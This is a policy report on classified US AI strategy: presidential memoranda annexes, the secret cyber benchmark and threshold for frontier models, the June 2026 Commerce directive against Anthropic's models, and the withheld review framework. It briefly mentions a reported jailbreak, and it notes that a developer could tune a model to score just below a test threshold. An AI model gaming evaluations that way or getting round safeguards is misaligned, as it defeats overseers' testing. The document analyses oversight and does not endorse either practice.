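# Classified government AI strategy and how outsiders can challenge it

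## What classification is and what outside challenge requires

A government's AI strategy is the set of documents that set out how its agencies will use artificial intelligence and what it will ask of the companies that build the most capable systems. Governments publish much of this and keep the rest secret. For example, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026) is a public document that sets policy for AI in the military and the intelligence agencies, but it also orders a classified annex within 90 days.

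Secret plans contain mistakes, as public ones do. An outside critic may know more about a technical point than the officials who drafted the plan, but has to guess at what they wrote. How effectively the critic can challenge the plan depends first on the rules of secrecy.

### Who may classify, and at what level

President Barack Obama issued the current American classification rules in December 2009 as Executive Order 13526, published in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). That office, part of the National Archives, supervises the classification system. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the office's director, Michael Thomas, described it as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Lauren Harper points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's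 Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that the system rests almost entirely on executive order. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute. A president could therefore rewrite most of the rules on AI secrets without a vote in Congress.

Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, meaning the power to declare something secret. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, several of which easily cover AI: military plans and weapons systems, intelligence methods, technological matters relating to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems. The official must also reasonably expect that unauthorised disclosure could damage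 national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. Because of the second condition, a company's tests of its own model seem to fall outside the order unless the company did the work for the government.

The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure is expected to cause. Information is Confidential, the lowest level, if the expected result is damage, Secret if it is serious damage, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave damage. The order defines damage broadly, as harm to national defence or foreign relations, but does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave". Harper finds the basic phrase so vague that she wants Congress to set up a task force to define it.

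Under the order, an official in significant doubt about whether to classify information should not classify it, and one in doubt about the level should choose the lower. The order also forbids classification to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. But private parties have no right to enforce the order in court, and the ban applies only to the motive for classifying, so an official who classifies a plan for a sound reason also hides any errors in it.

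Few people hold original classification authority: the president, the vice president, officials the president names, and those officials' delegates. Obama's list, in the Federal Register's *Original Classification Authority* (2010), gives Top Secret authority to the national security adviser, the director of the White House science office, the secretary of defence and the director of national intelligence, among others. It gives the secretary of commerce only Secret authority. Under the Department of Commerce's regulation, *Classification, Declassification, and Public Availability of National Security Information*, none of the department's officials may originally classify anything as Top Secret. This is relevant to AI because the department includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body.

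Cleared CAISI staff could still write Top Secret reports, as long as another agency had made the original decision to classify the information. Anyone who summarises or extracts classified information carries its markings over to the new document, and needs no original authority to do so. This is called derivative classification, and nearly all classification decisions are of this kind. In 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The oversight office then stopped publishing government-wide totals because the agencies' data were so poor. A single decision to classify a hacking test, for example, can carry over into hundreds of later reports without anyone reconsidering it.

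### Who may read it

A clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible for access to secrets. To see a classified file, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. The Information Security Oversight Office's text of the order defines a need to know as a determination, made inside the executive branch, that someone requires specific information to perform or assist in an authorised governmental function.

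For an outside critic, need to know is probably the harder condition to meet. A professor with a Top Secret clearance from an earlier job has no need to know a secret threshold for AI models merely because she could improve it. An official has to decide that checking the threshold is government work and that the professor should help with it. Agencies may waive the condition for historical researchers and for former senior appointees, but the appointees may see only what they wrote, reviewed, signed or received in office.

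Some classified material is held in compartments, each with its own list of authorised readers. A person who is not on the list cannot read the material, even with a Top Secret clearance. The order provides for these restrictions through special access programs. Only a few top officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level cannot protect it. The number of readers must be reasonably small. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head may limit the oversight office's access to its director alone.

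### How classification ends

On paper, no information stays classified indefinitely. The official who classifies it sets a date or event for its release. If the official can't identify an earlier date, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years, but agencies can exempt some of them, including war plans still in effect and information whose release would impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon system. Exempted records can stay classified for up to 50 years, and in some cases for 75 or more.

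These periods are very long for AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It provides for the government to have a powerful new model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other chosen partners. A memo about that model, classified in 2026 with the default marking, would stay classified until 2036.

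The official who classified the information can declassify it early, as can a successor or a superior with the same authority. In exceptional cases, an agency head may also declassify it after deciding that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. Leaked information formally stays classified. Political will at the top may matter more than any of these procedures. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, reported the president's remark about Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, and a former official's warning that careless releases could expose cyber exploits and get people killed.

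Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document for release, and can appeal a refusal to a panel of senior officials whose rulings only the president can overturn. More than 1,200 appeals were pending in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. Material that originated with the sitting president or the White House staff is exempt from these requests, so the public cannot use them to obtain much of the White House's classified work on AI while that president is in office.

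People who already have lawful access may challenge a classification that they think is improper. The order encourages them to do so, promises them protection from retribution and lets them appeal to the same panel. They can contest only the marking, so an analyst can use the procedure to argue that a threshold for AI models should not be secret, but not that the threshold is too high.

The British government classifies its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. HM Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) bases the protection at each tier on the impact of a compromise and the likely interest of hostile actors. The Ministry of Justice's *Government Classification Scheme* explains that OFFICIAL covers the vast majority of government information, including routine administration, so it is not equivalent to the American Confidential tier.

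### Classified, withheld and never written down

Agencies also withhold a great deal of unclassified material. Some of it is labeled Controlled Unclassified Information, which means agencies must protect it. The Information Security Oversight Office (2026) was still issuing guidance on that program in September 2026. Agencies simply choose not to publish other material, such as an early draft or a test result that a company supplied in confidence. No one needs a clearance to read an unclassified document, so officials who want an outside expert's opinion of one can often just send it.

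A document can be classified and withheld on other grounds at the same time. Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. The White House says it finalised the framework on August 1, 2026, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) by Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that sued for the text. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of withheld records, which includes a seven-page framework withheld on three legal grounds: classification, secrecy under another statute, and privilege for internal advice. If the government declassified those seven pages, it could still try to withhold them on the other two grounds.

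Officials don't write everything down. The order's definition of information includes any knowledge that can be communicated, so a spoken decision can be classified too. But automatic declassification applies to records, and a request for review has to describe a document or other material well enough for the agency to find it. If officials agree in a meeting to disregard a bad test result, and the minutes give only the outcome, neither procedure can release their reasons, which remain only in the memories of the people who were there.

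Outsiders often cannot tell which of these conditions they face. If the existence of a record is classified, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has it.

### Who writes AI strategy

Several offices write America's AI strategy documents. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a role close to CAISI's. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the public White House documents in the table. Most of the other entries are tasks that NSPM-11 or Executive Order 14409 assigned.

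| Author | Kinds of document |
|---|---|
| White House | The AI Action Plan (July 2025), the National Cyber Strategy (March 2026), executive orders, presidential memoranda and their classified annexes |
| Defence department, now called the Department of War | The directive on autonomy in weapon systems, with yearly reviews; other military policies and guidance on AI |
| Intelligence agencies | Analyses of foreign AI; with the defence department, a joint strategy for managing AI risk and standard methods for testing AI systems |
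| National Security Agency (NSA) | The threshold, set through classified tests of hacking ability, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" |
| CAISI and AISI | Results of tests on AI models |

The White House has already published much of its share of the strategy. Its memorandum gives officials more discretion over the testing methods, which they are to write at "appropriate classification levels" and publish "where appropriate". CAISI and AISI mostly supply evidence that other offices use to set strategy, and the United States keeps the two jobs separate. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA sets the threshold for covered models. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, is consulted on the design of the testing process, but the order does not name it among the offices that the director must consult on the threshold.

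### What a challenger needs

Outside challenge means criticism of a strategy by people who do not answer to those who wrote it and who can get errors corrected. It requires four things. Critics need access to the evidence and assumptions behind a decision as well as its wording. They need the technical competence to see what is wrong with them. They need independence, so that neither their income nor their career depends on the goodwill of the people who wrote the strategy. They also need a way for their findings to change the decision, which in practice means that someone with the power to act on the criticism must answer it.

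In a hypothetical case, an agency decides in secret that a model needs review once it can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks. The agency's testers give each model one attempt at each task, but real attackers can try as often as they like. One model completes 40 tasks at the first attempt and so is not reviewed, although it would complete 75 if given twenty attempts at each task.

A university researcher who has studied repeated attempts for years could quickly spot the error, but she has never seen the test. She publishes a general warning, and the agency replies that it has taken the point into account, which she cannot check. A congressional lawyer with full access reads the file and sees nothing odd in the words "one attempt per task". An engineer at the company that built the model reads the file and notices the error, but says nothing because a correction would put his employer's model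 under review. A retired government specialist, who has no stake in the outcome, reads the file at the agency's invitation and writes a careful memo. Nobody at the agency has to answer it, and the test is not changed.

Big AI developers are in a position like the engineer's. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that it was big companies that had read the unpublished White House framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The big developers have access and plenty of competence, but the framework covers their models, and they may gain from rules that their smaller rivals cannot read.

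American classification rules make it hard for a critic to have both access and independence. Before she can read a classified plan, one or more agency officials must find her eligible and decide that she has a need to know. Those officials will often work for the agency whose plan she wants to criticise.

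## The classified annexes to the presidential AI memoranda of 2024 and 2026

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), an earlier presidential memorandum on the same subject that President Joe Biden signed on October 24, 2024. Both memoranda have a classified annex, a secret attachment to the public text. Almost everything outsiders know about the annexes comes from a few lines in the memoranda and a remark to reporters.

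### The 2024 annex

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, mentions its annex in two places. The opening section gives the annex's subject as "additional sensitive national security issues", including ways to counter adversaries' use of AI. In the reporting rules, Biden told seven departments and offices, among them Defense, Commerce and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to report to him each year on their work on the tasks he had assigned, including those in the annex. The annex therefore contained orders as well as any analysis of threats.

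On the day of release, officials told reporters that most of the memorandum was unclassified and that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats", according to AFP's *US unveils national security memorandum on AI* (2024).

Anything beyond that description is inference, although "primarily" and "including" allow for other subjects. A reader could reasonably guess that Biden used the annex to tell intelligence agencies what to collect on foreign military AI, because in the public part he had already ordered a review of intelligence priorities to improve the detection of foreign threats to the American AI industry. The Commerce Department's place on the reporting list is much weaker evidence that it had secret tasks, because it had plenty of public tasks to report on, such as testing AI models before release.

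The officials' description is probably accurate but incomplete, and they had a reason to sound reassuring. AFP noted that more than a dozen civil society groups had complained to the administration in July 2024 that little was known about the AI in use at the largest intelligence and security agencies. The phrase "adversary threats" is also vague, and could cover a foreign army's drones or surveillance of people in the United States whom an agency suspects of helping a foreign state.

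The first yearly reports were due in July 2025, six months into Trump's second term. Trump rescinded the memorandum before the second reports were due, so agencies had to report on their work under the annex at most once.

### The 2026 annex

Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". Biden's reporting rule treated the annex as part of his memorandum, so the old annex almost certainly lapsed too. The public text of NSPM-11 does not declassify the old annex, and Trump's staff could copy parts of it into the new one without any outsider finding out.

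Section 3(d) provides for the new annex in a single sentence, with a 90-day deadline that fell on September 3, 2026. The sentence is less informative than Biden's. It describes the subject only as "sensitive national security issues", gives no example, and does not say who should write the annex, although Trump named the officials responsible for nearly every other task in NSPM-11.

Biden's annex seems to have existed when he published his memorandum, whereas Trump published NSPM-11 with a promise to add the annex later. The experts who assessed NSPM-11 in June 2026 were therefore assessing an unfinished directive, and they could not have read the annex even with a security clearance.

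There appears to be no public report on whether the White House met the deadline. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued with the memorandum, does not mention the annex. Neither does *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), an account of Trump's recent AI directives published in the month of the deadline. These omissions are weak evidence that the annex is late, since the White House has no evident duty to announce a classified document.

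A late annex could delay changes to agencies' AI policies. Section 3(e) requires agencies to bring those policies into line with NSPM-11 after officials issue "the guidance called for in this section", which may include the annex. An outsider who finds an agency's policy unchanged at the end of 2026 can't tell whether the agency is slow, is waiting for the annex, or has already made the change in a classified document.

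### How the public part and the annex fit together

There are good reasons to split a directive into a public part and a classified annex. The public part reaches people without clearance, including most suppliers. In NSPM-11, for example, Trump demands that no company be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, and tells agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against his policy. Firms must be able to read this threat for it to work. An annex suits instructions that would help an adversary, such as which foreign systems to watch. On this model, the public part sets the policy and the annex applies it to sensitive cases.

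But nothing in either memorandum commits the president to that model. For example, the public part of NSPM-11 bans using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The annex could define which surveillance counts as authorised, forbid an agency some lawful uses as well, or exempt a particular program from another public safeguard. The public text would read the same in every case. Neither memorandum has a public clause on which part prevails if the two conflict, and in each, both parts carry the authority of the same president.

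Agencies must carry out both memoranda consistently with applicable law, so an annex cannot lawfully permit what a statute forbids. But outsiders cannot check how the annex's drafters interpreted the statute.

The executive branch has also held that a president may depart from a published order without telling anyone. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed this in December 2007, when he read out part of an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal advice binds the executive branch. According to the opinion, a president who departs from an executive order has not violated it but has "modified or waived it". *The New Era of Secret Law* (Goitein 2016) recounts that the president did not have to give public notice and that a 2008 bill to require it never came to a vote. The opinion concerned executive orders, but a memorandum such as NSPM-11 is unlikely to bind a president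 more tightly. The memorandum's public text could therefore be out of date even if the annex is harmless.

The government sometimes releases the classified part of a policy later. In May 2013 President Obama issued classified guidance on capturing or killing terrorism suspects abroad, and a brief public fact sheet. The government released a redacted version of the guidance in July 2016, after almost three years of litigation. Goitein found far more detail in it than in the fact sheet, and nothing that would obviously help a suspect escape a strike. The fact sheet had left out standards and procedures that officials could have published from the start.

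### What the two public texts require

The table compares the public parts of the two memoranda.

| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A separate framework lists them; officials must publish it as far as feasible | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Other risky uses | "High-impact" uses need testing, human oversight and continued monitoring, among other safeguards | No such category; officials must write a governance policy within 90 days |
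| Oversight inside agencies | Chief AI officers, governance boards, and privacy and civil liberties officials | Commanders and agency heads are accountable |
| Waivers | Agencies set up a process to waive requirements for high-impact uses | Agency heads may exempt a company from contract termination for up to a year |
| Reports | Yearly inventories of high-impact uses; yearly accounts of work under the memorandum and its annex | Written notice of each contract waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days |

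The framework is probably the main loss for outside critics. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that the framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. A critic could read it and object that it omitted a dangerous use. Trump's rescission of "associated guidance" presumably covers the framework, and EPIC finds no equivalent in NSPM-11.

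The governance policy that Trump ordered may restore some of these safeguards, since he wants it to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. It was due on the same day as the annex. NSPM-11 does not require the policy to be published.

The new surveillance ban is less useful to critics because it forbids only what is already unauthorised or unlawful, so an agency that believes its program is legal can continue it. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, asks whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress has the authority to set the limits. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. EPIC also objects to the memorandum's references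 to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because these protections also cover noncitizens who count as US persons.

Reporting under Biden's memorandum was also fairly closed. The inventories went to agency heads and the president's national security adviser, and the yearly accounts went to the president. Neither president ordered a report to Congress. But the public text of NSM-25 did disclose that the annex assigned tasks and that someone in the White House was to be informed about them. The public text of NSPM-11 gives no such information about its own annex.

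Experts disagree about how much changed. The White House describes NSM-25 as a burden on AI adoption, full of "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) also presents NSPM-11 as a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change" once the rhetoric is set aside. Klare finds new caution in NSPM-11, but he is comparing it with Trump's policies of 2025. The annex to NSPM-11 could change any of these assessments. For example, if it kept most of Biden's prohibitions, Horowitz would be closer to right than the public text suggests.

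### Who receives presidential directives

Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials and Biden addressed his memorandum to 26, all in the executive branch. Trump's list omits the secretary of commerce, who was on Biden's list and whose department contains CAISI. The lists show who received the public memoranda and are only a rough guide to who may read an annex. Some addressees may have no need to know its contents, and the White House can share the annex with officials not on the list.

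Members of Congress often do not receive secret directives. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that presidents did not routinely notify Congress of new national security directives and that none of the relevant committees regularly got copies. Goitein reports that George W. Bush's administration withheld the classified annex to a directive on keeping the government running after a catastrophe, even from the House Committee on Homeland Security, and that in 2012 Senator Richard Lugar complained that the Obama administration had refused to share a directive bearing on the future size of the nuclear arsenal. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration appears to have said publicly whether any committee received its AI annex.

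The two AI memoranda are nevertheless fairly open by the standards of such directives. By Goitein's count, presidents issued 276 national security directives between 1989 and 2016. They published 44 of these immediately, about 16 percent. Another 21 had both public and classified elements, such as a public directive with a secret annex or a secret directive with a public fact sheet. In 2016, 120 of the 276 were still unavailable to the public.

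The public sometimes does not learn even the subject of a presidential directive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Burst of New Presidential Directives* reports that when Obama issued his forty-first directive in July 2016, the public knew the subject of only one of the previous ten. That one concerned control of nuclear weapons, and its text was secret.

Trump's second administration had published most of its directives by autumn 2025, according to Harper, who studies government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation. But she could not find out what the sixth directive was about, so the foundation filed information requests with several agencies. Critics of the AI annexes have more to start from, because they know that the annexes were planned and know their general subject.

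### The "secret law" objection

Elizabeth Goitein, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that many secret directives are a form of law. She defines law as any government pronouncement that officials treat as binding and that sets a standard for future conduct. She calls it secret if the public cannot read it, even when some members of Congress can.

Presidential directives can fit this definition well. The Justice Department has concluded that they bind the relevant agencies and do not lapse when a new president takes office. On that view, Biden's AI annex remained in force for more than sixteen months of Trump's second term, unless Trump secretly changed it.

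The objection is partly that people cannot oppose a rule they have never seen. Goitein's best example is from 1983, when a Justice Department policy revealed a directive by President Reagan. He had ordered polygraph tests for government employees during leak investigations and required former officials with access to highly classified information to submit their writings for review before publication. Congress quickly blocked both provisions, which it could hardly have done if the directive had stayed secret.

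According to *Secret Law* (2018), a Georgetown Law Journal article, the executive branch has consistently asserted its authority to keep legal rules secret, courts have often agreed, and Congress has been almost entirely passive. In lawsuits over presidential directives, government lawyers have argued, with mixed results, that disclosure would damage national security and that a president's communications with subordinates are privileged.

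Robert Litt, then the top lawyer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, made a narrower argument about the classified annexes that Congress attaches to its yearly intelligence bills. In a letter that FAS published, he pointed out that each act gives legal force only to the annex's schedule of authorised spending. The rest, he said, expresses a committee's views, which agencies ordinarily follow out of courtesy. FAS accepted the correction. A congressional staff member also agreed with Litt on the law, but said that the committees expect agencies to comply with the rest of the annex and that agencies do so.

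Litt's argument is hard to apply to a presidential annex, because agencies must follow a president's lawful orders, and Biden expected a yearly account of the work his annex assigned. The better defence is that an annex may contain no law in Goitein's sense. An order to study one foreign weapon, for example, is a single task, and she objects less to secrecy about particular operations than about general and lasting rules. The public texts do not show which kind of instruction the AI annexes contain.

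Goitein concedes that a rule could in theory be so detailed that publishing it would expose a target or an operation. She thinks such rules are rare, and that officials allowed to hide them end up hiding ordinary rules too. An annex about adversaries' AI has a stronger claim to secrecy than most, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn what American agencies are looking for. That risk would not justify hiding a general rule on how agencies may use AI on people in the United States, if either annex contains one.

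## The unpublished rules for reviewing frontier models before release

Outsiders know much more about Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days before NSPM-11, than about either annex. The order is public. Officials still haven't published the rules they wrote to carry it out, but people briefed at the White House have described them to journalists. The rules affect when companies and the public can use a new AI model.

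### The order step by step

Section 3 of the order covers "advanced cyber capabilities", which in practice means a model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Such a model can help defenders find and repair flaws, but it can also help attackers find them first. The order is meant to give the government, and then selected organisations, a head start.

Officials first need a test. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to score a model. It is unclear who runs the test. In the Federal Register text, the process exists "to assess" models, which suggests that agencies do the testing, but the White House fact sheet describes a process that companies may use to assess their own models. A company that runs the test itself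 sees the tasks and may notice a bad one, which it probably won't if it hands over its model and gets back only a score.

In the second step, the NSA director sets the threshold for covered frontier models. The order gives no number for this threshold and doesn't describe what a model at that level can do. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials can decide whether to tell a developer why its model met the threshold.

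The order is unclear about who decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, but the phrase most naturally refers to determining the threshold itself. Developers may "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model under development qualifies, but the order does not name the official who answers them, set a deadline for the answer or require reasons. It provides no appeal, and its last section contains the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable in court.

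If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the developer's secrets and guard against theft by insiders. This period comes before release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which receive the model early partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does. If the government used its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for six weeks, the public would wait about ten weeks.

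All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. That wording covers only section 3, so it does not stop an agency from using powers it already has under other laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers section 3 the most consequential part of the order for AI developers.

The order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the threshold is also classified, but that the order does not classify the voluntary framework. The table follows that division.

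| Step | Who acts | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model's hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA develop the process | Classified |
| Setting the threshold | Director of the NSA | Classified |
| Deciding whether a model is covered | The developer asks; the order names no official to answer | Scores shared "as appropriate"; procedure withheld |
| Government access for up to 30 days | The developer, by choice | Terms withheld |
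| Early access for trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them | Criteria and names withheld |

### The June directive and its withdrawal

The government intervened in a release before any of these steps was ready. The intervention came three days after the AI company Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. On the afternoon of June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's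 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The letter cited national security authorities but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the concern. The company believed officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in which a user asks Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Officials described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic also reviewed a report it took to be the basis for the directive. It said publicly that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

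Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government had not disclosed the directive's text, so outsiders could not check this account against it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its objection was specific enough for an independent expert to test part of it by giving GPT-5.5 the same code. A company told only that its model had exceeded a secret score could not have made such a specific objection.

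The Commerce Department relented in stages. In late June it allowed Anthropic to restore some access to Mythos 5. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the company with significant progress in addressing the risks of the "Covered Models". He probably meant only the models covered by his department's directive, because the NSA director's threshold for the order's similar term, "covered frontier model", was not due until August 1.

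Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. He wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the two sides had worked to strengthen the models' security. Neither account establishes whether Anthropic was right about the jailbreak. The government may have dropped the controls because of the company's argument, its technical changes or both.

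Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that "a license is no longer required" to export the models or to share them with foreign nationals in the United States. The June directive had therefore amounted to a licence requirement, imposed ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any authority to create one. The directive and the order are legally compatible, because the directive relied on export controls and section 3(c) of the order limits only section 3. But a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review now had reason to wonder what would happen if it refused.

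OpenAI had a similar experience the same month. On June 26 it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not want this process to become "the long-term default". OpenAI released the models more widely on July 9. The limited release closely resembled the trusted-partner step in Trump's order, but it came weeks before officials had finished the rules for that step.

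### GOLD EAGLE

The order's vulnerability clearinghouse became public sooner. Section 2(d) required the Treasury and other agencies to form a body to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and help distribute fixes in order of urgency. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) named the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as the agencies working with industry, and said the clearinghouse had already begun collecting and ranking flaws.

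There is a clear reason to keep an unrepaired flaw secret, since an attacker who reads about it can use it, but that reason usually weakens once most users have installed the repair. The government could keep the flaws secret and still describe the clearinghouse that handles them, but its announcement did not name the participating companies or give the number of flaws received or repaired. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its budget for the 2027 fiscal year.

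### Who has read the framework

On Monday, August 3, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline". CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official gave no details of its contents. The next day, White House staff went through the text with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three people familiar with the discussions who said there was no plan to publish it and only participating companies would get the details.

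Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says Google also attended, puts the number of companies at more than ten, and names the Office of the National Cyber Director as host. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found a month later that still only a few people had seen the text.

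Accounts differ on when the biggest companies saw the framework. Axios reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor reported on the morning of the meeting that these companies and Meta had yet to see details of the framework. Both reports could be right if the companies had commented on an early draft but not yet seen the finished version.

### What journalists learned about its contents

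Several people briefed on the meetings described the text to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the text defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The developer of a closed-source model keeps the trained model to itself and lets customers use it only through the developer's service. Axios' sources said the framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

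This definition is hard to reconcile with the order, under which the NSA director sets a threshold based on hacking ability alone. Perhaps the classified threshold makes the definition precise, so that a model counts as a national security risk once it reaches a certain score. Or officials may have left themselves room to cover a model for other reasons. A developer with only the framework would have to guess which is right, though someone with both documents could quickly find out.

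The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, confirmed this with three people familiar with the policy. Axios adds that the text expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that in August open models were less capable than the best American closed ones, which may be why officials thought they could exempt them.

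The exclusion of open models is one choice that outsiders could usefully have debated. The order has no exception for them, and section 3(a) refers only to what a model can do. If an open model reached the NSA's threshold, its developer could not recall it after release, so a prior review would arguably matter more than for a closed model. However, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models improve security and speed up innovation, and according to Yicai, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft all oppose early restrictions. All three companies attended the meeting. Independent researchers on either side had no comparable chance to comment on the exclusion and learned of it only from leaks.

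The leaked terms for government access are more conventional. Officials would hold the model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees could use it and keep detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense because later training can change what a model does. But submitting a model that late leaves less time to fix a serious problem without delaying the release.

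These details come from anonymous sources, who may have read the text quickly or only heard it explained. The most reliable detail is probably the exclusion of open models, which two news organisations reported separately, though they could have spoken to some of the same people.

### Whether the reasons for secrecy cover the procedure

The White House has said very little about why it withheld the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", and the next day the White House declined to comment. Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comments from outside experts, or something else. The order does not require publication, but the lack of a requirement is not a reason to keep the framework secret.

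In Protect Democracy's lawsuit, however, the government later listed classification among its grounds for withholding the text. The August official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified all or part of the document afterwards. If the whole text was already classified on August 4, everyone who went through it at the White House should have held a security clearance, but none of the press accounts mentions this requirement.

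Since officials have explained so little, the fairest way to test the decision is to consider the best reasons for it and what each one justifies. The reasons for withholding the benchmark tasks are strong. If the tasks were published, a developer could train a model on them, and its score would then mean little. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from them which kinds of attack worry the NSA most.

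The case for keeping the threshold secret is weaker. A developer who knows the threshold could tune a model to score just below it during testing, but officials are more likely to share the threshold with developers than with anyone else, so secrecy gives little protection against this. It mostly keeps the number from foreign governments and from academic researchers, who have no model to get through the test. The number could show a foreign government roughly how capable American officials think a model must be before it is dangerous, though that government would not learn much without the tasks.

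Parts of the procedure also deserve protection. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The government therefore has a reason to hide where it stores a model and how it guards the building. A public list of electric utilities with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal the model. Companies' technical secrets need protection as well, but these appear in what companies submit and need not appear in the general rules.

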